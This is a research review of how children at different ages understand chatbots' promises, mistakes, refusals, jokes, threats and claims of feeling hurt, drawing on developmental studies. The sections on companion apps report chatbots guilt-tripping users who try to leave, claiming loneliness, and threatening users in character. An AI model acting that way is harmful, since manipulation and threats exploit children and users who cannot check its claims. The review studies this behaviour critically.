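There is good evidence that children know about the makers, but not that they think about what the makers want. Andries and Robertson found that children knew about the makers of smart speakers, and Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found in 2024 that nine- and ten-year-olds knew that the information Google finds originally comes from people. Children can know these things without thinking about the makers' motives, just as they can know that a company made a bicycle without wondering how the company earns its money.

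Even the older children who said that programming left Alexa no choice were describing a limit on what Alexa could do, but people also program it for a purpose. A ten-year-old who says "It has to say that because they programmed it" has explained what made Alexa say something, but may not have asked why someone would want a child to hear it.

Children probably start asking this question late, because young children find it hard to recognise mixed motives even in other people. In the story about the kittens, the woman who speaks is also the one who benefits, but with a chatbot the child has to think beyond the speaker to a company that isn't part of the conversation. Probably few children under nine do this without prompting, though no study described here measured it.

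The difference between a toy's goal and its company's goal matters when the toy has limited free hours each month. When the hours run out, a child who considers only the toy's goal may think it has stopped wanting to talk, while a child who knows about the company's goal can see that the company wants the parents to pay. The two goals don't always conflict. A company whose reputation depends on children learning to read has good reason to make "I want to help you read" come true.

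### One sentence at four ages

The table shows how children of different ages might interpret this statement from a chatbot without a humanlike body: "I want us to be friends, and I promise I'll always be here." "Measured" means researchers tested children of about that age, with machines or people as stated. "Inferred" marks a prediction that goes beyond those tests.

| Age | "I want us to be friends" | "I promise I'll always be here" | The company's part |
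|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **Measured (machines):** about two in three children aged three to six said a smart speaker could like others as a friend. **Inferred:** the child believes the sentence and expects friendly behaviour. | **Measured (people):** "I promise" is a surer sign than "I might". **Inferred:** the child expects an answer every time. | **Inferred:** the child doesn't think about a company. |
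| 7 | **Measured (machines):** children up to this age are more likely than older ones to say a device can go against its programming. **Inferred:** the child thinks the chatbot has decided to be friends. | **Measured (people):** the child blames someone who breaks a promise on purpose, but excuses someone who couldn't keep it. **Inferred:** the child blames a silent chatbot unless there is an obvious cause, such as a flat battery. | **Measured (machines):** children know that people made it. **Inferred:** they don't connect the promise with what those people want. |
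| 11 | **Measured (machines):** children aged eight to eleven more often say that programming leaves a device no choice. **Inferred:** the child hears a line that someone wrote or programmed. | **Measured (people):** children this age do not yet understand that a broken promise is still a promise. **Inferred:** if the service closes, the child may decide that it was never a real promise. | **Inferred:** the child can see why a company wants users to return, but may need prompting. |
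| 15 | **Measured (machines):** about three in four British teenagers said AI companions can't feel. **Inferred:** the teenager takes the wish as part of a character. | **Measured (people):** by thirteen, most can tell a promise from a prediction. **Inferred:** the teenager knows that the chatbot can't guarantee its own future. | **Inferred:** the teenager often suspects a commercial motive. |

The prediction for eleven-year-olds' view of friendship is the most likely to be out of date. In Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend*, Flanagan suggests that older children become less ready to see Alexa as an intelligent friend because they have discovered what it can't do. Chatbots can now do more, such as write a poem on request, so some eleven-year-olds may keep the younger children's view for longer.

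The fifteen-year-old's scepticism may also protect them less than the table suggests, because teenagers can grow attached to a character without believing it wants anything. Children are probably most likely to misunderstand the promise at around seven. A child of that age can hold a speaker responsible for breaking a promise, may still believe a machine chose to make it, and probably doesn't know that a company decides whether the chatbot will be there tomorrow.

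## Predicting how children read statements about mistakes, lies and harm

When a chatbot breaks a promise or gives a wrong answer, a child may decide that it made a mistake, lied or was joking. Mistakes, lies and jokes differ in what the speaker knew and wanted, which young children weigh less heavily than adults do. For the same reason, an adult hears "I would never hurt you" as a statement about the speaker's intentions, but a four-year-old may take it as a guarantee that nothing bad will happen.

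### From outcomes to intentions

In 1932, Piaget reported that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose. Older children said the opposite. Later psychologists have repeatedly found that children give more weight to intentions as they grow up, but still disagree about when this happens.

In *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (2013), Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues told two short stories to each of 293 children aged four to eight. In one pair, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror. Another boy throws a ball at the mirror but misses, and the ball lands in the box. A researcher checked that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether each boy should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy".

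Four-year-olds condemned the character who did harm by accident in 59% of their answers, and the rate was about 40 percentage points lower among eight-year-olds. Answers about the failed attempt changed less with age, becoming harsher only among children who had heard the accident story first. The table shows the children's first answers, with all ages combined.

| What the character did | "Naughty" | "Should be punished" |
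|---|---|---|
| Caused harm by accident | 34% | 53% |
| Tried to cause harm and failed | 77% | 56% |

Like adults, the children relied more on intention when they judged naughtiness and more on the result when they judged whether punishment was deserved. Four-year-olds did not make this distinction, but it appeared at five and grew until age eight. A six-year-old might therefore say that a chatbot that gave dangerous advice wasn't bad but should still be in trouble.

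A question's wording can make children seem less interested in intentions than they are. In two older studies, researchers described accidents, such as a girl hitting an animal called a "dax" when she meant to stroke it, and then asked questions such as "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?" The sensible answer is no, whatever the girl meant. Most adults in those studies also answered by outcome alone. *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) repeated the studies with 169 children and adults and added a question about the person, such as "Is Anne good, bad or just okay?" With this wording, four- to five-year-olds gave intention and outcome about equal weight, and children from five or six relied mainly on intention.

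Acting out the story also helps children judge by intention. *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* reports that even three-year-olds judged puppets by their intentions when the outcomes were uninformative. When intention and outcome conflicted, four-year-olds still judged by intention, but three-year-olds did not judge the puppets differently.

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that young children may understand intentions but think people should be careful. Children judge an accident more harshly if the person was careless. If this explanation is right, "I didn't mean to" is a weak excuse to a five-year-old, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer may seem negligent even to a child who believes it meant well.

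### Telling a mistake from a lie and a lie from a joke

A speaker who makes a mistake doesn't know the truth, while a liar knows it and wants the listener to believe something else. A joker also knows the truth but expects the listener to see it too. To recognise a joke, a child may therefore have to work out what the speaker thinks the listener believes, which is harder than recognising a mistake.

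Preschoolers can tell a mistake from a lie if the question makes the choice clear. In *Breaking the Mold*, Siegal and Peterson (1996) showed two teddy bears to children aged three to five. Only one bear had seen that some bread was mouldy, but both told a friend that it was okay to eat. Many children at each age answered correctly when the researchers asked them to choose between lying and being mistaken, rather than between lying and not lying.

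Children may not distinguish lies from mistakes when nobody offers them the choice. Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013), in *Right and righteous*, found that young children showed little awareness that the words "lie" and "mistake" depend on what the speaker knows. The children focused mainly on whether the statement was true. So a five-year-old who says "It lied!" about a chatbot may mean only that what it said was false.

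Young children sometimes keep believing a speaker even when they know that speaker has said something false. *Epistemology for Beginners* reviews experiments in which three-year-olds kept trusting a malicious person who had misled them, for up to ten turns in a row. Children become good at rejecting false statements at around four or five, but they may still be lenient about some of them. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, Chinese four- and five-year-olds were more inclined to call an untrue statement true if it benefited both people than if it benefited only the speaker.

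Children take longer to learn to understand jokes, especially when the speaker says the opposite of what they mean. In *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children’s Comprehension of Irony*, Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026) told 168 children aged six to ten about a boy who adds a block to a girl's tower and makes it collapse. The girl tells him, "You did a great job." In responses to this and a similar story, six-year-olds recognised that the girl was dissatisfied and criticising the boy about 40% of the time, and ten-year-olds did so 83% of the time. Even among ten-year-olds, only about two in five responses reasonably explained why she had said it.

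Children who missed the irony altogether usually thought that the girl was sincere. In some of the older experiments that Zhao and colleagues review, children more often took sarcasm for an attempt to deceive, but the researchers who ran them asked different questions. Psychologists also disagree about when children first understand irony. According to *Understanding of ironic and literal utterances in 4–9-year-old typically developing children*, some have found signs of understanding at three or four, while others have found that eight-year-olds still struggle.

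Children take even longer to learn to recognise teasing and white lies. *Do They Really Mean It?* reports that eight-year-olds understood literal statements about as well as adults, but that children were still getting better at recognising teasing and white lies between eight and twelve. A nine-year-old may therefore not realise that a chatbot is teasing.

### When a machine says something false

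There is little research on whether children call a chatbot's false statement a lie. Some do, including a child in an Uppsala study who said of the AI that "he just lied", but it is less clear what they mean by the word. A language model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so the way it states something gives a child few clues about whether it is true.

The child's beliefs about what the chatbot knows probably matter more. Young children rated Fluffo, the GPT-4 panda, as nearly as knowledgeable as a parent. A child who thinks a chatbot knows everything may rule out ignorance and conclude that a wrong answer was deliberate. But the child may equally conclude that the answer is right and someone else is wrong. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which children who had seen a reliable robot tended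 to say that the human was the one who made mistakes.

The closest recent evidence on chatbots built on large language models comes from children who made their own. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in which 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 set a chatbot's purpose, rules and manner, then tested and revised it. Children aged 10 to 13 made 34 chatbots for hobbies and entertainment, and set up 10 of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One child's instructions included "Never admit you're wrong."

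Another child had made one chatbot to be wrong and one to be right, and called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This child seems to have judged the chatbots by whether they worked as intended, not by whether what they said was true. However, the child had made these chatbots, and might judge a homework helper more harshly if it gave a wrong answer without warning. The interviewers also asked about trustworthiness, not lying, and a child could call a chatbot trustworthy while still thinking that it lies.

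In the same workshops, a child who made an intentionally wrong chatbot turned its confidence "way up" so that it would sound sure. The child set the academic chatbot's confidence to medium so that it would accept correction. At least some children of this age know that a chatbot can sound certain and be wrong, though they had just had lessons on this.

### Whom children blame

A child can blame the machine, the people who made it or the person using it. Whether children blame the machine seems to depend partly on whether it appears to act on its own. *Children’s psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, a dissertation on five- and seven-year-olds, found that signs of independence led children to credit a robot with more intentions, which in turn led them to hold it more accountable for what it did. Five-year-olds also attributed more of a mind to the robot than seven-year-olds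 did. If this result extends to chatbots, young children will often blame the chatbot itself, because it answers without anyone visibly controlling it.

Children who learn how a machine works may shift some of the responsibility for its actions to its makers. Ozturk and colleagues cite research by Druga and Ko in which children who trained their own machine-learning models became more sceptical of what devices could do and attributed more agency to programmers. Agency isn't the same as blame, but a child who thinks a programmer made the choice could blame the programmer instead of the machine.

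Children may also learn to blame the user for a chatbot's false answers, and the software in Ozturk and colleagues' workshops could have encouraged this. When a child gave a chatbot vague instructions, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to include plausible errors until the instructions were good enough. The children would have seen the errors go away as their instructions improved. This teaches them to write clearly, but it could also suggest that errors are the fault of whoever wrote the instructions.

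Adults divide blame in much the same way. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior (2025)*, participants judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly. Some blamed the programmer, while others thought the person in the scenario should have known the AI's limits or stopped arguing with it. Children probably blame an AI's makers less often, since many don't think about what the makers want.

An apology could change whom a child blames. *Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents* describes characters who ripped up another child's picture. One of them said, "I'm sorry, I thought this was my picture." Five-year-olds value a reason like this, which shows that the character didn't mean to do harm. A chatbot may therefore do better to say "Sorry, I thought you meant the animal, not the baseball bat" than "Sorry, I got that wrong". This is an inference from human characters,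 and a drawback is that "I thought" presents the chatbot as having beliefs.

Children may blame a machine without thinking it could *want* to do harm. The dissertation supports only the conclusion that five- and seven-year-olds who see intentions in a robot hold it more responsible. The Uppsala child's "he just lied" is also ambiguous, because a child can say this about a false answer without thinking the speaker is dangerous.

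### What children may already fear

Whether a sentence gives a child a new fear depends partly on what the child already worries about. Some children in the Australian survey felt that a chatbot had tried to control them, but a child could feel this without expecting an AI to hurt anyone. Children who played with Fluffo reported little fear, but Fluffo is a friendly red panda, so this is weak evidence about whether children find AI frightening.

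Neither result measures how many children fear that AI will harm people, so a writer should allow for both children who have never thought about it and children who are very worried about it. The predictions below about reassurances, refusals, jokes and threats come mainly from research on human speakers.

### "I would never hurt you"

"Hurt" is an easy word, but it covers both accidental and deliberate harm. When a chatbot says "I would never hurt you", an adult understands that it is ruling out only deliberate harm. A child under about five or six, who gives more weight to results, may expect the chatbot never to cause any pain, including by giving bad advice. The word "never" makes this misreading more likely, because children under seven tend to treat even a friendly prediction as something that must come true.

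"Would" is probably difficult too, since the child has to imagine a situation in which the chatbot could do harm and then understand that it wouldn't. Some four-year-olds may reject the idea that it could do harm. In a pilot for their main experiment, Cushman and colleagues told 20 four-year-olds about a boy who wanted to break a mirror and did. In eight of the answers the researchers excluded, children denied that he had wanted to break it. Cushman and colleagues think young children have some difficulty accepting that people sometimes want to cause harm. These children may be less likely to suspect the chatbot of bad intentions, but the word "hurt" could still frighten them.

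An older child can find the sentence worrying for a different reason. People usually deny things that someone might suspect, so the child may wonder why the chatbot mentioned harm. Children become more likely to make this inference from about seven, because it requires thinking about what the speaker expects the listener to believe. The risk is greatest when the chatbot offers the reassurance unprompted. If a child has just asked "Are you going to hurt me?", the child is already afraid, and avoiding the question could make the fear worse.

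### "I can't help with that, it could hurt someone"

Four- and five-year-olds can understand that words sometimes lead to harm. In *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, Fedra and Schmidt (2018) had an elephant puppet make obviously false statements, such as calling a spoon a cat. In one version, the experimenter had warned that a wrong statement would make an owl lose her gems. In another, a wrong statement would only put a paper ball in a box. The 24 children judged the false statements more harshly when the owl would lose her gems, rating them 3.29 on average on a scale from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), compared with 2.54 in the paper-ball version. In a second experiment, children were also harsher when the puppet meant to cause the harm.

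The experimenter had explained exactly what would happen, and the puppet repeated it. A chatbot's refusal leaves out nearly all of this. A five-year-old who asks what happens if you mix two cleaning products has to work out that "it" means the mixture, not the question or the chatbot, and that "someone" could be the child. "Can't" may mean either that the chatbot doesn't know the answer or that a rule prevents it from giving one. "Could" is easier, since even three-year-olds treat "might" as less certain than "will", though they may not see why something uncertain is a reason to refuse.

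The child may also feel accused, even if they asked out of curiosity and meant no harm. Young children often condemn people who do harm by accident, and they may judge themselves the same way. By eight, most can probably distinguish "this could be dangerous" from "you were trying to be bad". The refusal may make a child afraid of the cleaning products, which is good if the fear is no greater than the danger. It is less likely to make the child afraid of the chatbot, which appears to be protecting people.

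### Jokes and stories about machines taking over

Suppose a chatbot says, "When robots take over the world, I'll tell them you were nice to me." A six-year-old knows most of the words, though perhaps not "take over", but has difficulty recognising that the speaker doesn't mean it.

This joke is probably harder than the irony in Zhao and colleagues' stories. Children could see that the tower had collapsed, so they had evidence that "You did a great job" wasn't sincere praise. They can't check whether robots will take over, and they may have heard adults discuss the possibility seriously. The chatbot is also a machine, so it may seem to know what robots are planning. Children who miss the joke will probably take it as sincere, as most of those who missed the irony did. Children still find teasing difficult between eight and twelve, so some ten-year-olds may be unsure too.

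Explaining a joke afterwards may not fully correct a child's misunderstanding. Zhao and colleagues cite research on educational television in which irony gave children false ideas about unfamiliar objects, and later corrections did not always remove them. If a chatbot jokes about a robot plan and then says "Just kidding!", a six-year-old may therefore still be left with the impression that the plan exists.

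A story is safer if it begins and ends clearly. Even a young child can tell who wants what in "Once upon a time, a robot wanted to be king", and the robot is a separate character from the chatbot. That separation weakens if the chatbot tells the story in the first person or continues it after the child has stopped playing. A story can still frighten a child who knows it is made up, as a book can.

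### Threats in character

Some Character AI bots threatened adults with weapons in ParentsTogether Action's tests. In a threat, the speaker announces harm rather than denying it or joking about it, as in the other sentences. Threats are usually made in words that preschoolers know. The only thing a four-year-old would find difficult about "I'll hurt your mum if she takes me away" is the idea that the speaker is only a character.

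Very young children treat "I will" as a strong sign that something will happen, which makes a chatbot's threat worse for them. Three-year-olds are also poor at disregarding a speaker who has misled them, so an empty threat yesterday may not reassure them about one today. Five-year-olds are better able to reject a false statement, such as a claim that a spoon is a cat, but they have no easy way to check what a voice in a toy says it will do at night.

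By about eight, many children can understand that a villain in a story is pretending. They can still think the character is bad, since children at every age from four to eight condemned some characters who tried to do harm and failed. Teenagers will usually know that no weapon exists, but a bot that also insists it is a real person undermines that knowledge, which protects them. A threat about a parent may lead even a child who doubts it to keep the conversation secret.

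### One sentence at five, eight and twelve

Suppose a chatbot tells a child, "I would never hurt you." Later it says a plate is cool enough to touch, and the child burns a finger.

| Age | What researchers measured | What the child probably concludes (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | **People:** children begin to judge naughtiness more by intention than punishment, but condemn accidents more often than older children do. They value a reason in an apology. **Machines:** they attribute more of a mind to a robot than seven-year-olds do. | The chatbot hurt me, so what it said wasn't true. The child may call this a lie without thinking that the chatbot planned it. Saying why it got the answer wrong may help. |
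| 8 | **People:** children excuse most accidents, and understand literal statements about as well as adults do. **Machines:** children of eight and over more often say that programming leaves a device no choice. | It didn't hurt me on purpose, so it made a mistake. The child may still think that someone should switch it off or fix it. |
| 12 | **Machines:** some children aged 10 to 13 judged chatbots they had made by whether they did what they were meant to do. | It can't feel a plate, so it shouldn't have answered. The child may blame the chatbot, the company or themselves for asking. |

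The prediction for twelve-year-olds is the least certain, because Cushman and colleagues tested nobody over eight, and the children in the workshops were making chatbots rather than dealing with harm from a chatbot's advice. The five-year-old's reaction is the easiest to misread. When the child says "It lied to me!" to complain that the plate was hot, an adult may explain that the chatbot has no bad intentions.

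## Predicting how children react when a chatbot says it can be hurt

Some chatbots talk as if users could hurt their feelings. Miko 3 sometimes said it would be sad if a tester left, and some Character AI bots claimed to feel abandoned while the user was away.

When a chatbot says it can be hurt, it claims to have feelings and gives the child a reason to stay, apologise or stop. That reason depends on the child believing the claim, because people are most reluctant to harm things they think can feel. "That's not fair" also implies that the chatbot has moral standing, meaning that someone can wrong it as well as damage it. "Please don't switch me off" presents switching the chatbot off, which a child may have to do every bedtime, as a harm.

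### The robot that didn't want to go into the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) tested how children respond when a machine protests. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, met the robot Robovie, which told them about coral, asked for help moving a ball, played I Spy and asked for a hug. During Robovie's turn to guess in I Spy, a second experimenter came in and said the robot had to go into the closet.

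Robovie objected that this wasn't fair, because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. "That hurts my feelings that you would say that to me," Robovie said. At the closet door, Robovie said it was scared of the dark and of being alone, but the experimenter put it inside anyway. Each child then answered questions for about 50 minutes.

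| Child's answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| If Robovie said "I'm sad", I would feel I needed to comfort it | 83% | 93% | 67% | 81% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
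| Robovie should have a vote in presidential elections | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

Children agreed with Robovie's complaint about the game more readily than they objected to it being put in the closet, possibly because they had watched the experimenter interrupt its turn but had only the robot's word that it was scared. Their sympathy also had limits, since most thought a person could own Robovie. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, although two-thirds of them would still have felt a need to comfort it. The nine- and twelve-year-olds did not differ reliably.

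This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants take to be autonomous. According to Live Science's *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids*, two technicians ran Robovie from another room. At the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought a person at a computer was controlling the robot, and 81% of the participants said that child was wrong. So suspicion of a hidden operator can't explain most of the answers. The children met Robovie in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, and the operators made it more capable than it could then have been on its own. In conversation, it may have been closer to today's chatbots than to other robots of its time.

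A more serious limitation is that every child heard Robovie protest. No comparison group saw it go without protesting, so nobody can tell how much hearing "I'm scared" added to the effects of the robot's friendliness, the hug and the interrupted game.

Some of the children may also have been playing along, as the depiction account would suggest. Kahn and colleagues doubt this, partly because of a 2010 study by Rachel Severson, who asked children aged seven and ten whether they had to *pretend* that a robot dinosaur could feel their touch. Children said they were pretending when asked about a stuffed dog, but those who attributed social and moral qualities to the dinosaur said they weren't pretending about it.

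### How children's judgements differ from adults'

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults about a boy named Matt who pushed Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. Participants rated how much this hurt Drew and how much Drew could feel anger, fear, hunger and happiness, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

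| Drew | Hurt, children's rating | Hurt, adults' rating | Can feel, children's rating | Can feel, adults' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.78 | 2.27 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Robot | 2.40 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| Toy bear | 2.04 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Adults thought the robot was about as hard to hurt as the toy bear. Children rated the robot's hurt closer to the boy's, and thought Matt deserved about as much punishment for mistreating the robot as for mistreating the boy. But they also gave the toy bear a high score for hurt. Some may have been pretending or reacting to how mean Matt was.

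The researchers then asked 148 children aged five to ten whether it was okay for Matt to do this to each kind of Drew. The older the children were, the more acceptable they found it to mistreat the robot or the bear, compared with the boy. Children were more likely to object if they believed Drew could feel fear and hunger. Beliefs about his self-control and ability to tell right from wrong mattered roughly half as much. This suggests that a chatbot will get more sympathy by claiming to be sad than by claiming to be clever, if the child believes it.

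In a final experiment, 151 children aged five to ten could keep four tokens to spend on a prize or give some to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Giving left them with fewer tokens for themselves, so it was a better test of concern than a spoken answer. Children gave more to characters they thought had more of a mind, and older children gave less to the robot relative to the boy. However, some children gave tokens to the rock, and every child chose in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous.

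Chatbots without bodies may get less sympathy than these robots. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015), 120 children aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15 met either a humanoid robot or a similar on-screen character, which a person then hit with a book. Most children judged hitting the robot morally wrong, but fewer said so about the on-screen character. The younger children objected more often in both cases. A talking toy is more like the robot, and a chatbot on a phone is more like the on-screen character.

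### What children mean by "not okay"

Children may object to mistreating a machine because they think it has feelings, because it belongs to someone or because hitting things is bad behaviour. *Empathy or Utility* (Oh, Zhang and Xu, 2025) examined the reasons children give. Eighty children aged four to eight made up stories with a person or an AI, then answered questions about how to treat their partner. The children said they should treat both kinds of partner well. For the person, they mentioned feelings and needs, but for the AI, they mainly talked about keeping it useful. One child compared mistreating Alexa to "buying an entire house and smashing it." Another said that such devices are quite expensive.

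These children generally denied that AI has feelings, but about two in three of the younger children in Xu's smart-speaker study said the speaker felt emotion. Differences in the children's ages, the questions they were asked, and the speaker's statements that it had its own preferences may partly explain the gap.

Children can also give the same answer for opposite reasons. Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness* reports that the children in Flanagan and colleagues' study thought it was wrong to hit or yell at Alexa or the Roomba vacuum cleaner, even though they believed the Roomba had little ability to think or feel. One ten-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone sensors. Another said that "the robot will actually feel really sad."

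Kahn and colleagues used a stricter test to separate moral objections from other kinds. A child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or harm to Robovie. Although 54% of the children had said it was "not all right", only 31% met all three conditions. The test may undercount moral objections, since only 74% met the conditions when asked about putting a person in the closet. A child could also pass without believing that Robovie has feelings, because "it wasn't fair to him" counts as a reason. Eight of the 90 children scored high on moral concern for Robovie but fairly low on seeing it as having a mind or as a social partner.

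Concern for an owner doesn't fully explain why children object to harming a robot. The interviewers asked children to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth with robots but no people. In that story, 79% said it would not be all right for the aliens to crush Robovie for recycling, although no human owner would lose anything. Some may still have objected because they thought it wasteful.

What the machine says may influence the reasons children give. Robovie had just said that it was hurt and scared, and about half the reasons children gave for not putting it in the closet concerned its welfare. The children who talked about Alexa's price had only been making up stories. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that Robovie's protest caused the difference, but an experiment could test this by having the same chatbot tell some children, and not others, that it is hurt.

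### "Please don't leave, I need you"

Claims of hurt are particularly useful to a company when a user is trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The share of replies that were emotionally manipulative averaged 37.4% across five of the apps, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced none.

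In many of these replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something interesting to come. In about a fifth, it implied that leaving would hurt it. Such replies followed roughly 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps.

The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes before saying goodbye.

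| Jessie's reply | Average time the person stayed |
|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds |

The needy reply kept people longer than a friendly goodbye did, but judging by their own ratings, guilt was not the reason. Many were being polite. In a sample of people who wrote back, 54% answered courteously and 21% pushed back. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In another experiment, adults who read this reply were much more inclined to give up the app than those who read a neutral one. Guilt might matter more after months with the same companion.

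All the participants were adults, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a subject for future research. But adolescents also use AI chatbots as companions. In a 2025 study cited by CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, 72% of American adolescents had done so. The figure in the Australian survey was 8%, but that survey counted only products marketed as companions. In a briefing, the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2026) warns that socially or emotionally vulnerable adolescents are especially likely to find such chatbots trustworthy and feel close to them. Less is known about young children. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* treats as an open question how they understand toys that comfort them and seem to return affection.

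The best available evidence on how children might respond to a chatbot that says "I'll be sad if you go" comes from a study of the robot Robovie. Most of the children said they would feel a need to comfort Robovie if it were sad. When it complimented them on their orange shoes, 58% didn't correct it, even though their shoes weren't orange. Over a third of these children explained that they wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward, and one said they didn't want to "embarrass him".

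Many children aged nine to twelve are therefore likely to stay a little longer or reassure the chatbot, even if they aren't sure that it has feelings. Fifteen-year-olds will probably do so less often. Children under about seven are harder to predict. Many think that a chatbot can be sad, and few will suspect that a company benefits when they stay, but they may also wander off. These predictions are inferences, since none of the studies above measured how long a child stays after a chatbot says it will be sad.

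### Should a children's product claim to be hurt?

One argument in favour is that being kind to a machine lets children practise kindness, whatever the machine feels. In *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022) argue that children develop good character partly through play. Imaginary friends and toys that children treat as people let them practise affection and moral reasoning, and robots could do the same.

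Kahn and colleagues also worry about machines that never object. A child who can order a robot around all day may get used to treating it as a servant, and will miss some of the give and take that children learn from their friends. A child might also try out cruelty on a machine that doesn't protest. On this view, a protest like Robovie's teaches the child that other people have limits.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow disputes the first argument. He thinks that cruelty to a robot can reveal a bad character but that kindness to one doesn't show a good character, because kindness aims at the welfare of beings that can feel, and a wise person knows that a robot has no welfare. It seems too demanding to expect that wisdom of a five-year-old. Constantinescu and colleagues likewise hold that Aristotle's requirements for true friendship apply only partly to children.

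The argument from practice supports letting children care for machines, but it gives no particular reason for the machines to say that they suffer, because a child can also practise kindness on a silent doll. Constantinescu and colleagues themselves want designers to avoid robots that return affection as a true friend would, which is hard to reconcile with a toy that says it will miss the child.

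The main argument against a chatbot saying it can be hurt is that the claim is probably false and a child can't check it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this about their own robot, and are troubled both by machines that accept any treatment and by machines that claim human qualities they lack. In at least some situations, a toy can avoid both problems. It can object to rough treatment by saying "I could break", or insist on finishing its turn because those are the rules of the game. It can also tell a story about a sad character without claiming to be sad itself. No study in this report has tested whether these approaches teach consideration as well as a claim of hurt would, but they don't require the child to believe anything doubtful.

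When a child stops hitting a toy because it says it can be hurt, the child learns something that is also useful with people. Such claims are least justified when a child says goodbye. A child who stays because a chatbot says it will be lonely learns to feel responsible for a product's feelings, and the kindest children are likely to find it hardest to leave.

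## Judging whether a child will believe what a chatbot says

A child who doubts that a toy gets lonely will find it easier to switch the toy off at bedtime. Psychologists study such doubts as part of selective trust, a child's preference for some informants (people or machines that can give the child information) over others, based on cues such as past accuracy. Nearly all of the experiments are about facts, such as the name of an unfamiliar object, so they are a good guide to whether a child will believe what a chatbot says about penguins, but a poorer guide to whether the child will believe it when it says "I want to help you."

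### How a selective-trust experiment works

The experiment usually begins with accuracy trials, in which the child watches two informants name familiar things. One names them correctly, and the other makes mistakes such as calling a ball a shoe. The experimenter then brings out an object the child has never seen. In some versions, the child first chooses which informant to ask for its name, which shows whom the child expects to know it. The informants then give different invented names, such as "modi" and "toma", and the child decides which is right. Psychologists say the child *endorses* the informant whose answer the child picks.

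Children who prefer to ask one informant don't always favor its answers. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in which five- and six-year-olds preferred to ask an Amazon Echo rather than a person about obscure animals, but endorsed the Echo's answers no more than the person's.

Invented words are useful because no child can already know the answer. But the child has to pick one, so a child who says "modi" may think the speaker who used that word is probably right, or may just like that speaker more.

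Some researchers leave out the accuracy trials to see how children treat an informant they know nothing about. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play an online word game with a partner on video, either a woman or the humanoid robot Nao. Each object had three possible names, and the partner suggested one. In the first round 62% of children followed the robot and 61% followed the woman. Random guessing would give 33%, so most children start by believing either one.

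### Machine or person, by age and topic

By about five, children seem to care more about whether an informant has been right than about whether it is human. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues, described in The New Daily (2023), a robot named familiar objects correctly and a woman named them wrongly. Five-year-olds then tended to accept the robot's names for new objects, whether the robot was Nao or Cozmo, which looks like a small truck. Brink and Wellman reported in 2020 that preschoolers learn new words from a robot that has been accurate but not from an inaccurate one.

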